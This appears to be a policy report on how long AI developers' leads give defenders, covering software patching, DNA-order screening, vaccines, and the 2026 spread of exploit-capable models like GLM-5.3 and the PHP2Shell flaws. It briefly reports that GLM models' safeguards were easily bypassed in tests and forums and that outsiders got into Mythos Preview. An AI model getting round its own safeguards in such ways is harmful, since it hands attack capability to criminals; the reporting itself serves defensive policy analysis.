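Project Glasswing's partners are among the organisations best able to protect themselves. *Beyond Glasswing*, an article by Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) for the legal and security site Lawfare, contrasts them with hospitals, water companies and port authorities, which run old systems and can't compete with banks for security staff. These organisations have survived partly because few skilled attackers had time for them, a protection that cheap AI attacks remove.

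Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access, which they think gives defenders valuable time, but they argue that this time will be wasted unless someone also brings the benefits to weaker defenders. Under their proposal, a government would first decide whom to help, starting with energy, water, transport and communications, and with software that many sectors share. It would then pay for tools that a hospital or water company can run. They cite an American programme that is spending over $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. Finally, the government would send engineers to install the tools and work alongside the staff. Ee and Kraprayoon think companies won't do this unprompted because such customers are few, varied and poor.

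Wider access to the model itself brings a risk that is easy to underestimate. According to Bloomberg, a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day that Anthropic announced it, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* (2026) relays. That happened with only a small group of approved organisations. If each organisation has an independent chance p of letting an outsider in during the lead, the chance that at least one of n does so is

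1 − (1 − p)^n

If p were 0.5%, an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 organisations and 92% with 500. Weaker defenders probably have a higher p, since the poor security that makes them need help also makes their accounts easier to steal. A stolen account would do less damage than stolen weights, because the developer can close it. But an outsider who used it for a week could build many exploits at the speeds Xiao and colleagues measured.

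Organisations at risk can get much of the benefit without using the model themselves. A hospital with no programmers gains little from a tool that finds flaws in source code it doesn't have. It gains more if access goes to the makers of its software, or to the companies that monitor its network, which can serve hundreds of hospitals with one approved account. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest starting with such providers. Extending early access to more suppliers, including those outside the United States, therefore seems a better use of a short lead than extending it to every organisation at risk.

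Even this plan may take longer than one lead. Ee and Kraprayoon note that training skilled staff could take years, and they assume that open-weight models trail the leading models by about eight months, slightly longer than the measured lags in cyber capability. Engineers on loan could start within months if a government had already hired them. A programme that begins only when a leading developer announces a new model would mostly help defenders facing the next model.

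### A browser, a library and a hospital device

The estimates below add up the steps to show who can finish in time. They use the figures above, and assumptions where nobody has published a measurement. Four months is about 122 days, and seven months is about 213.

Suppose finding and confirming a browser flaw takes 14 days, the length of the whole Opus 4.6 search of Firefox. The fix would take another 14 days, based on the open-source average, followed by 19 for the release and 11 for installation, based on Windows. That totals 58 days, so a browser maker could lose two months to late notice or slow preparation and still finish within a four-month lag.

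Whether a volunteer-run library can be patched within the lead depends on how long the flaw waits for experts to confirm it. If they confirm it within 30 days, the maintainer fixes it in 14, and products that contain the library deliver the fix to users within another 45 (the period researchers customarily allow after a patch), the total is 89 days, which also fits within the lead. But most of Anthropic's findings had not reached a maintainer after nearly five months. If the wait is 150 days instead of 30, the total is 209 days, so a typical finding would use up even a seven-month lag without any complications.

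Now suppose the same library runs inside a hospital's infusion pump. The library's fix is ready on day 44 if the flaw was near the front of the queue. The manufacturer then needs, say, 60 days to build the fix into the pump's software and test it. The hospital updates its pumps every six months, which adds an average wait of 91 days. The pump is therefore patched on day 195 on average and day 286 at worst. If followers catch up after four months, the average pump remains open to attack for another 73 days, while the library's fix is already public for anyone to study. If they take seven months, the average pump is patched 18 days before they catch up, but in the worst case a pump is still exposed for 73 days afterward.

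## Defences that take longer than the lead

Software patches reach even the last device, an infusion pump, within ten months. Other defences take years because they depend on factories, clinical trials or legislatures as well as on code. A lead of four to seven months covers only part of that work.

### How long different defences take

The quickest defences take days. When a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, became public in December 2021, security companies began blocking attacks with new firewall rules within a day. Anthropic took ten days to ban the accounts behind the espionage campaign of 2025. But a firewall rule stops only attacks that match a known pattern, and nobody can withdraw a follower's model once its weights are public.

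Guidance and training take months. A US policy on high-risk biological research, dated 20 July 2026, gives federal agencies up to 120 days to issue guidance on it, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The full 120 days would use up a four-month lead, and they don't include the time the government took to settle the policy. Institutions must also train their researchers every year. If staff hear about new threats only on a fixed yearly date, a warning issued at a random time reaches them six months later on average.

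Equipment takes longer. In March 2020 the US government announced that it would buy 500 million respirators over 18 months. It was competing with every other country for masks at the time, so a calmer purchase might go faster, though it would also have a weaker claim on the budget. Industrial control equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years. If operators replace it only as it wears out, a seven-month lead is enough to replace about 5% of it:

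7 ÷ (12.5 × 12) ≈ 0.05

Some software work also takes years. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose Operation Patchlight, a national effort in which AI companies, maintainers and industry would use leading models to find and fix flaws in open-source code. They expect it to take three years.

Legislation can take longer still. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 51 months later. Legislators added those duties to the proposal during the negotiations. California's SB 53 took about a year from its introduction to come into force, but its main duties are to publish documents and report incidents.

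### Vaccines and the 100-day target

The 100 Days Mission is an international goal to have a vaccine ready for first use within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. Cepi, a partnership of governments and philanthropies that funds vaccine development, is one of its main backers. Cepi, RAND Europe and Brown University have studied how defence and health agencies could work together towards it, according to Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026).

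The Covid-19 vaccines took more than three times as long. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. That was still much faster than the previous record of about four years, for the mumps vaccine.

A four-month lead may not be long enough to produce even a 100-day vaccine, because the two periods start at different times. The lead starts when a leader's model gains a dangerous ability. The 100 days start when somebody recognises a new disease, which may be long after followers have caught up. Until the disease is recognised, vaccine makers don't know which virus to target, so during the lead they can only prepare, for example by keeping factories on standby and developing vaccine designs that they can adapt quickly.

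Building that capacity takes years. Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026) reports that Cepi wants $3.6 billion for its work from 2027 to 2031. Cepi's head, Richard Hatchett, lists deliberately engineered threats among the reasons. A universal flu vaccine or an antiviral that works against many viruses would avoid the problem of the two clocks, because doctors could have it before an attack, but researchers have pursued a universal flu vaccine for decades.

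### Rules on ordering DNA

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic code needs physical DNA or RNA, and many laboratories order theirs from specialist companies. Screening means comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. The need for it has been clear since 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software for companies to use voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the steps American companies and governments have taken since then as reactive.

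Many large suppliers screen orders, but until now little has compelled them to. The head of one such company calls the industry's shared protocol "largely an honor system" (Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). He points out that a supplier that skips the checks may win the order.

The current American rules on nucleic acid synthesis screening go back to President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* dates to October 2023. A framework followed on 29 April 2024. Just over a year later, a new executive order directed agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. It takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the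 second order and four years after the first.

The new policy is stricter than the old one. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA in a laboratory, which must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

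The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and closing that gap requires a law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced one on 29 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter for mandatory screening that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed in June. NTI wants Congress to pass a combined bill early in the session that begins in January 2027, with binding rules within another year. Even on that schedule, a widely supported measure would take about two years to go from bill to rules.

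An American law would still not cover suppliers in other countries. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and a buyer could order from whichever country has the weakest screening. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, arguing that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers.

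Partial coverage protects less than it seems to. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the goals of the non-profit Sentinel Bio for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and customers, and 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, then 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. Someone who tried five suppliers at random would have a good chance of finding one that let it through:

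1 − 0.72^5 ≈ 0.81

However, if the first supplier to catch the order alerts the police, the buyer has only a 28% chance of succeeding before anyone reports him. That makes the new duty to report flagged orders one of the more valuable parts of the American policy.

### Measured against the lead

The table shows how late each defence would be if work began on the day a leader gained the capability. Four and seven months are the ends of the measured range for cyber capability. Twelve months is a generous allowance for biology, where nobody has measured the lag.

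| Defence | Time needed | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banning an attacker's accounts (Anthropic, 2025) | 10 days | In time | In time | In time |
| Agency guidance on an existing US policy | Up to 120 days | Just in time | In time | In time |
| Yearly staff training | 6 months on average | 2 months late | In time | In time |
| US respirator purchase planned in 2020 | 18 months | 14 months late | 11 months late | 6 months late |
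| US screening law for all suppliers, on NTI's schedule | About 24 months | 20 months late | 17 months late | 12 months late |
| US screening policy for federally funded buyers | 29 months | 25 months late | 22 months late | 17 months late |
| Operation Patchlight, as planned | 36 months | 32 months late | 29 months late | 24 months late |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 51 months | 47 months late | 44 months late | 39 months late |
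| Cepi's next vaccine programme | 60 months | 56 months late | 53 months late | 48 months late |
| Replacing control equipment as it wears out | 10 to 15 years | At least 9 years late | At least 9 years late | At least 9 years late |

Several of these figures come from plans, which may slip. An emergency could also speed up the work, as it did for the Covid-19 vaccines. A bill protects nobody until it becomes law, but some defences help before they are complete. A third of a respirator stockpile, for example, protects some hospital staff.

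### Avoiding, defending and remedying

A society can rely on other defences besides its slowest one. Bernardi and colleagues trace the harm from an AI capability through five stages: a developer creates it, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. Rules on developers act on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the other three. Adaptation can make dangerous use harder or costlier (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy).

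One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Governments could avoid some attacks by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups across borders. Utilities could defend themselves by patching their systems and sharing information about attacks. If the power still went out, hospitals would need backup generators, and grid operators would need to have practised restarting the grid. These remedies work whichever flaw the attackers used, and they would also help in a power cut caused by a storm.

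In biology, the framework counts screening of DNA orders as avoidance, because it stops someone from getting the material for a virus. Respirators and cleaner indoor air are defences, because they make a released virus less likely to infect people. Remedies include antivirals, vaccines and early detection of an outbreak. Fist and colleagues want the US government to spend $80 million a year on detection, adding broad genetic sequencing to the existing monitoring of travellers, wastewater and patients.

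Incomplete measures can add up. If avoidance, defence and remedy each remove a share of the harm that reaches them (a, d and r), then

remaining harm = (1 − a) × (1 − d) × (1 − r)

If three measures each prevent 40% of the harm that reaches them, 0.6^3, or about 22%, of the harm remains. A government with a short lead might therefore do better to start a quick measure at each stage than to spend everything on one slow programme. The calculation assumes that the three measures fail independently, which is optimistic if the same understaffed hospital runs two of them.

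Bernardi and colleagues also describe adaptation as a cycle with three steps. People first identify, forecast and assess a risk. They then look for responses and compare them. Finally, they carry out the best ones and measure whether they work, then return to the first step. For the power grid, the first step might be a test of whether new models can attack control systems, the second a comparison of patching with backup power, and the third a drill that times how long a restart takes.

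DNA screening shows what happens when the cycle is too slow. More than twenty years after the poliovirus experiment, the United States is still putting its first binding screening rules into effect. Joshua and colleagues report that new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces of DNA mean that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They also warn that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without updates. They are already working on the next round of changes, but as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

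Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why known solutions stall: too few people understand them, institutions lack capacity, or countries fail to coordinate. For screening, the June letter suggests that understanding is no longer the main obstacle. Capacity and coordination remain obstacles, because the American standards agency's new duties depend on its funding and much of the industry is abroad.

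### When leads overlap

A leader may gain another dangerous capability before defenders have dealt with the last one.

Suppose that a new capability appears every four months, followers match each one after seven months, and one team needs six months to adapt to each. A single team finishes the first adaptation a month before followers catch up, but it finishes the second a month late and falls two months further behind with each one after that. Two teams that take alternate capabilities finish every adaptation a month early.

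| Capability | Leader reaches it | Followers reach it | One team finishes | Two teams finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | Month 7 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Second | Month 4 | Month 11 | Month 12 | Month 10 |
| Third | Month 8 | Month 15 | Month 18 | Month 14 |
| Fourth | Month 12 | Month 19 | Month 24 | Month 18 |
| Fifth | Month 16 | Month 23 | Month 30 | Month 22 |
| Sixth | Month 20 | Month 27 | Month 36 | Month 26 |

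The backlog grows here because there are too few people, so money could solve the problem. But if each adaptation takes 12 months however many people work on it, as a clinical trial might, hiring more teams only stops the backlog from growing. Three adaptations are then always under way, and each still finishes five months after followers have caught up. Since a new capability appears every four months, defenders are never fully protected.

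Leads could overlap much more than this. In its most worrying scenarios for automated AI research, IFP (the Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work) imagines jumps as large as Mythos Preview's arriving every week or every day. If one arrived each week and each took a team six months to defend against, defenders would need 26 teams. The example may also be too gloomy, because one defence can cover several capabilities. For example, a hospital with backup power doesn't need a new generator for each new model.

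### Can defenders stay one lag ahead?

Toner agrees with those who think defenders can escape this race by always using a better model than their attackers, but only in some cases and as part of a broader effort. Her examples are using GPT-6 to defend against GPT-5-level hacking, and using Claude 5's biomedical knowledge to develop vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4's help.

The argument is most convincing for new software. A company with access to the leader's model can use it to search each code change for flaws before release, and the search takes only hours or days. If the model finds every flaw that a follower's model could find, the company can fix them before they reach users. It can repeat this with each new model.

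The argument is much less convincing for biology. Fist and colleagues argue that information and practical know-how limit attackers more, while factories and other physical infrastructure limit defenders more. AI supplies information, so it helps attackers more. For example, Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after the virus's sequence came out, but the first authorisation took until December, so a model that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only two days. Hatchett expects AI to speed up the response to outbreaks, and it may help with choosing trial sites or running factories, but it would have to shorten trials and manufacturing to make much difference.

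Old software and equipment are another difficulty. A better model can find the flaws in a water company's controllers, but people still have to replace the controllers.

### Old flaws and new ones

Whether defenders can ever finish depends partly on whether they face a fixed stock of weaknesses or a continuing flow. Decades of programming have left a large but finite number of flaws in existing code. Programmers add new ones every month. The time needed to clear the stock is

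time = S ÷ (r − n)

where S is the number of old flaws, r is the number that defenders fix each month and n is the number of new ones each month.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a set of programs has 12,000 serious flaws that a given model can find, that programmers add 100 a month, and that defenders fix 1,100 a month. The defenders would clear the backlog in a year. In a four-month lead they would clear only a third of it, so they should start with the flaws that would do the most harm. Once the backlog is gone, they need to fix only 100 a month to keep up. A one-off effort started during a lead is therefore valuable even if it finishes after the lead ends, because it permanently reduces the remaining work.

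The stock of old flaws can turn out to be larger than it looked. If the next model can find 24,000 of them instead of 12,000, the work takes two years. Something like this happened with Firefox, where a newer model found 81 serious flaws after Mozilla's large clean-up in April.

Defenders can also reduce the flow of new flaws by checking code before release. Under a proposal that Fist and colleagues call the Great Refactor, AI would translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of memory errors. The aim is to finish before 2030. The translation would remove many old flaws and prevent programmers from adding more of the same kind, though it could introduce other kinds of mistakes.

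Screening also has to cover both a stock of known pathogens, which a government can list, and a flow of newly designed sequences. AI increases that flow because it can help people design sequences that keep a dangerous function without resembling anything on the list. An American screening standard was due to switch from checking sequences for resemblance to checking them for function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

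NTI wants any new law to require a review of the rules every two years, and the November policy requires one at least every four years. Even two years is more than three times as long as a seven-month lead, so screening depends on the standards agency updating its list and its algorithm far more often than anyone rewrites the rules.

### Starting on a forecast

If a defence takes T months and the lead lasts L, then to finish in time defenders must start

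T − L

months before any leader has the capability. With a seven-month lead, the 29 months of the American screening policy would require a start 22 months ahead. If forecasters expected a dangerous biological capability in January 2029, the government would have to begin by March 2027.

Defenders who wait until the leading developer has a capability before they start preparing have few options. In August 2026 Fist and colleagues assumed that Chinese and open-weight models trailed by about eight months, and concluded that the United States had around four months left to prepare before models as capable as Mythos became widely available. That was enough time for guidance and some patching, but not for the three-year programme they recommend in the same article. In the same month, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one exploit test.

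The US government has acted on a forecast before. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of DARPA and ARPA-H, its research agencies for defence and health. At least two years before Mythos Preview, the agencies invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to become widespread.

A government can't afford to prepare for every forecast, so it makes sense to start with slow defences that would be useful anyway, such as cleaner air and backup generators. Fist and colleagues want work on biological defences to begin now because it takes so long, even though measurements as of mid-2025 had shown no significant benefit to novices from using AI.

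Slow programmes must also keep their funding through years without an emergency. In 2025 the United States cancelled more than $700 million in funding for Moderna's bird-flu vaccine. That December, Cepi provided $54.3 million for the vaccine's late-stage development, less than 8% of the cancelled sum.

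## The test of 2026: from Mythos Preview to the October vulnerabilities

The events of April to November 2026 are the closest thing to a real test of the lead-time argument. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders. By September a follower had published the weights of a model that nearly tied with it on one exploit test. In October attackers tried millions of times to exploit flaws in the software behind most of the world's websites, but investigators confirmed few break-ins. People still disagree about whether the months of preparation kept that number low.

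### From April to September

Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, according to *Claude Mythos #2*. SC Media reported that the company expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to 12 months, which is between 7 October 2026 and 7 April 2027 if counted from the announcement.

Rivals with closed models moved sooner. A week after the announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which the programmer Simon Willison saw as its response to Mythos. OpenAI had trained this version of an existing model to refuse fewer security requests, so its release didn't prove that OpenAI had caught up. GPT-5.5 followed within weeks and also beat the earlier trend in AISI's tests. By July OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, which surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. From then on, the lead depended on the safeguards of at least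 two companies.

The US government briefly restricted exports of Mythos and of Fable, the public model of the same class, then lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added safeguards. Soon afterwards CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, began scanning government systems with Mythos, months after Anthropic's first partners had begun scanning their own. In May a Lawfare article predicted that limiting such models to approved users for 90 days would achieve less than people hoped.

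Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. When the security company Semgrep tested how well models spot one common type of access-control flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and the best Claude model tested scored 37%, on a measure that counts both missed flaws and false alarms. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison, whose company had access to Mythos, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit. People on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. But a consultant who follows those forums said that much of the AI-written malware in circulation wasn't very good.

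On 14 August Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios, the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Vetted security partners took part in the testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but paying customers could already use the model through the company's own service. Zhipu AI made GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further. It deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not intend the model's ExploitBench score to more than double, from 24.4% to 54.4%.

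Only 59 days separated the two models, and Zhipu AI added much of the missing skill in that time without building a new model from scratch. The trend had suggested that followers would need about 13 months to match Mythos Preview. This quick gain may explain why GLM-5.3 came close much sooner.

The two-week delay shows that a follower can choose to lengthen the leader's lead, though here not by much. Zhipu AI said that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Maintainers take about two weeks to patch a single serious flaw, so they could hardly have fixed all of these during the delay.

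| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public | 0 |
| 16 June | Zhipu AI publishes GLM-5.2's weights | 70 |
| 14 August | Zhipu AI announces GLM-5.3 and opens it to customers | 129 |
| About 28 August | End of the two-week delay for GLM-5.3's weights | 143 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 | 163 |
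| 29 September | Anthropic says that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" | 175 |
| 17 October | Amazon records the first known attempt to exploit the PHP flaws | 193 |
| 21 October | PHP's maintainers release patches | 197 |

If GLM-5.3 had the capability that mattered, the lead ended after about 143 days, or 4.7 months. It may have ended two weeks earlier, because Zhipu AI's safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed those safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude's safeguards. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI. Either way, the lead would have ended more than a month before the earliest date in Anthropic's estimate.

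A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, can run on a chip costing about $6,000, according to the blog jyn.dev. Anthropic gave this version public information about two known flaws, and it combined the two flaws into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40.

### Had the capability spread by October?

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, repeats his earlier judgement that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures". Fasano and colleagues also treat the two models as comparable. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's August announcement was mid-January to mid-February, before anyone outside Anthropic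 had used Mythos Preview.

The choice of starting date could explain some of this conflict. Epoch AI published the estimate in October, and counting back from mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI's general lag estimate counts back in this way, from each calendar day rather than from a model's release.

Even if August is the right starting point, both claims could be true. Barry's index combines many cyber tests, while Lambert and Anthropic focus mainly on building exploits, the skill that made Mythos Preview exceptional. GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview at that and still be worse at long attacks on a whole network, where open-weight models have usually lagged further.

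Tests on real software also gave mixed results. Besides its Firefox attacks for Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser during a session with Anthropic's researchers and combined them to read files from a computer. But when the security company Hacktron asked models to adapt an exploit for the PHP flaws to a new target, the leading developers' models succeeded within hours, while the open models Hacktron tested failed.

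It seems most likely that the capability had partly spread. By October a criminal with an open-weight model could do some of what Mythos Preview had done in April, but less reliably and against fewer kinds of target.

AISI could settle much of the question by running GLM-5.3 on the simulated network that Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts, but the comparison would need more than ten attempts per model. If Mythos Preview's true success rate is 60% and GLM-5.3's is 30%, testers need about 40 attempts with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the $46 that AISI estimated for an attempt with GLM-5.2, 40 attempts with GLM-5.3 would cost under $2,000. Testers would also need software written after both models were trained, to rule out recall from training data.

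### PHP2Shell: 81 days from discovery to patch

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, including every WordPress site. The flaws could let an outsider take over a web server without a password. Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, traces the first warnings about such attacks to 2004. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024, but nobody had managed to exploit it.

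On 30 July OpenAI invited Calif, a small security company, into its programme for searching open-source software. By 1 August a Calif researcher, Ryan Austin, had found several ways to attack PHP. Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August and sent a working demonstration three days later. OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* reports that PHP's maintainers confirmed on 15 August that the demonstration worked. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found the first flaw on 19 August and reported it on 24 August. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that OpenAI dates Calif's discovery to 11 August, the day Calif reported the flaw.

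The patches came out on 21 October. How long they took depends on which of these dates starts the count.

| Start | Days until the patches |
|---|---|
| Calif finds ways to attack (1 August) | 81 |
| Calif reports the first flaw (11 August) | 71 |
| PHP's maintainers confirm the attack (15 August) | 67 |
| Wiz finds a flaw independently (19 August) | 63 |
| Wiz reports it (24 August) | 58 |

These intervals are all shorter than the usual 90 days, but far longer than the two weeks that open-source maintainers take on average. OpenAI attributes the delay to the major changes that PHP's engine needed. The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. In its own post-mortem, published by early November, the foundation admits to management mistakes.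 The team had changed its mind several times about how to fix the weakness without breaking other people's extensions.

The maintainers had planned to release the patches on 22 October. But on 17 October, an Amazon decoy server recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them. Leaks spread on 20 October. A consultant posted about the coming patches after a contact told him there was no embargo. The software company Chainguard released its own fix more than six hours early, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The maintainers moved the release up a day, to 21 October, but exploits were circulating by about 02:00 UTC that day, 12 hours before the patches appeared, as Richter (2026) relays in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*.

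Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by that night. Its customers already had some protection because Cloudflare had switched on firewall rules against the attack about nine hours before the announcement, even for non-paying sites, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

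The US National Security Agency advised organisations to patch at once or disconnect, and Japan's prime minister asked everyone "to take action tonight", according to DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites*. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution, and the St. Louis Fed shut down its public database of economic statistics. Some of Wikipedia's services also went offline, according to Sabin (2026) in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*. People lost access to these services, although in most cases no attacker had got in.

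### Few confirmed break-ins

On 26 October the security company Dream Research reported that attackers had combined PHP2Shell with another flaw and gained full control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The researchers found signs that the attackers had used AI for some of their tools, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Wiz has seen no successful PHP2Shell attack in its own data.

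Twenty-four break-ins among a million attempts would be about one in 42,000. The true rate may be higher, because victims can take months to notice an intrusion and many never announce it. Hacktron gives a technical reason for the low number. An exploit that works on one server rarely works on the next, so attackers have to adapt it each time, which the open models in its test couldn't do.

Patching was quick at first. In Wiz's data, the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% in a week. If it kept falling at that rate, about 1% would remain after four weeks:

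0.33^4 ≈ 0.012

It probably won't, because the remaining machines are harder to fix. Nearly half of the organisations affected at the start still had at least one vulnerable machine after a week. Across the internet, 73% of PHP installations were running versions its maintainers no longer support. Volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý wrote fixes for some of those versions. PHP is also built into other products, such as firewalls, whose owners may not know they are running it. By 28 October the Dutch cybersecurity agency was tracking 757 products and did not yet know whether 354 of them were vulnerable.

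Defenders found the flaws by using the leading developers' models. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used both that model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It is less clear how much of a lead this gave them. According to *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* (Constantin, 2026), Calif says that it used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. If so, a skilled attacker with an ordinary account might have done the same work in August, provided they got past the safeguards. DT Next reports instead that Calif found the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol but exploited them with an unreleased OpenAI model, which would mean the defenders had a tool that attackers lacked.

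Mother Jones dates the OpenAI model's release to July. If followers took four to seven months, they would match it between November 2026 and February 2027. The patches came out before then, but many machines will probably still lack them when the followers' models arrive.

### The other October flaws

PHP2Shell was one of five serious security problems that became public between 16 and 23 October, a week that gave the month the name "Black October". Hacktron's account from early November makes it possible to compare when each fix was available and what harm followed.

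| Software | Fix available | Harm known by early November |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | 24 firewalls taken over |
| Brotli, a compression tool built into many web servers | 21 October | CISA lists it as exploited, with few public details |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and other malware, number unknown |
| GitLab, a service for storing code | 21 October | None reported |
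| Website certificates from the company eMudhra | Chrome blocked the weak keys within two hours of the report on 17 October | None confirmed |

The attacks on Plex are the clearest case of harm that a longer lead would not have prevented. A researcher publicly described the flaws on 16 October, more than two months after the fix came out. Attackers struck the next day and succeeded because many owners had never installed the fix.

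Even careful users made mistakes. The Alpine Linux team, which develops an operating system, ran its own copy of GitLab. Attackers targeted it on 20 and 21 October through an earlier flaw that GitLab had fixed on 12 October. The team had updated the software, but to the wrong version. It found no evidence of a break-in but couldn't rule one out, so it rebuilt the system and reset every password.

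There appears to be no published count of victims for the whole month. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert warns against drawing strong conclusions from the incident, because criminals were robbing such exchanges long before AI could help them.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

A few weeks before the October wave, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and that more than a month after its weights came out, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected a leak would have increased attacks but not created a new kind of danger. He thought people who warned of disaster had made a testable prediction that was likely to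 be wrong.

On 30 October he largely stood by this but said he was nervous about it. He acknowledged that he isn't a security expert and should have defined "fine". He had meant that the industry would be forced to make an expensive change in how it maintains its software, which he thinks people will manage. He conceded that the word would seem too mild to someone who hadn't expected a turbulent period, and he gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted instability instead of catastrophe. In April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he had already called this case more nuanced than earlier alarms about open models because the threat to computer systems was so tangible.

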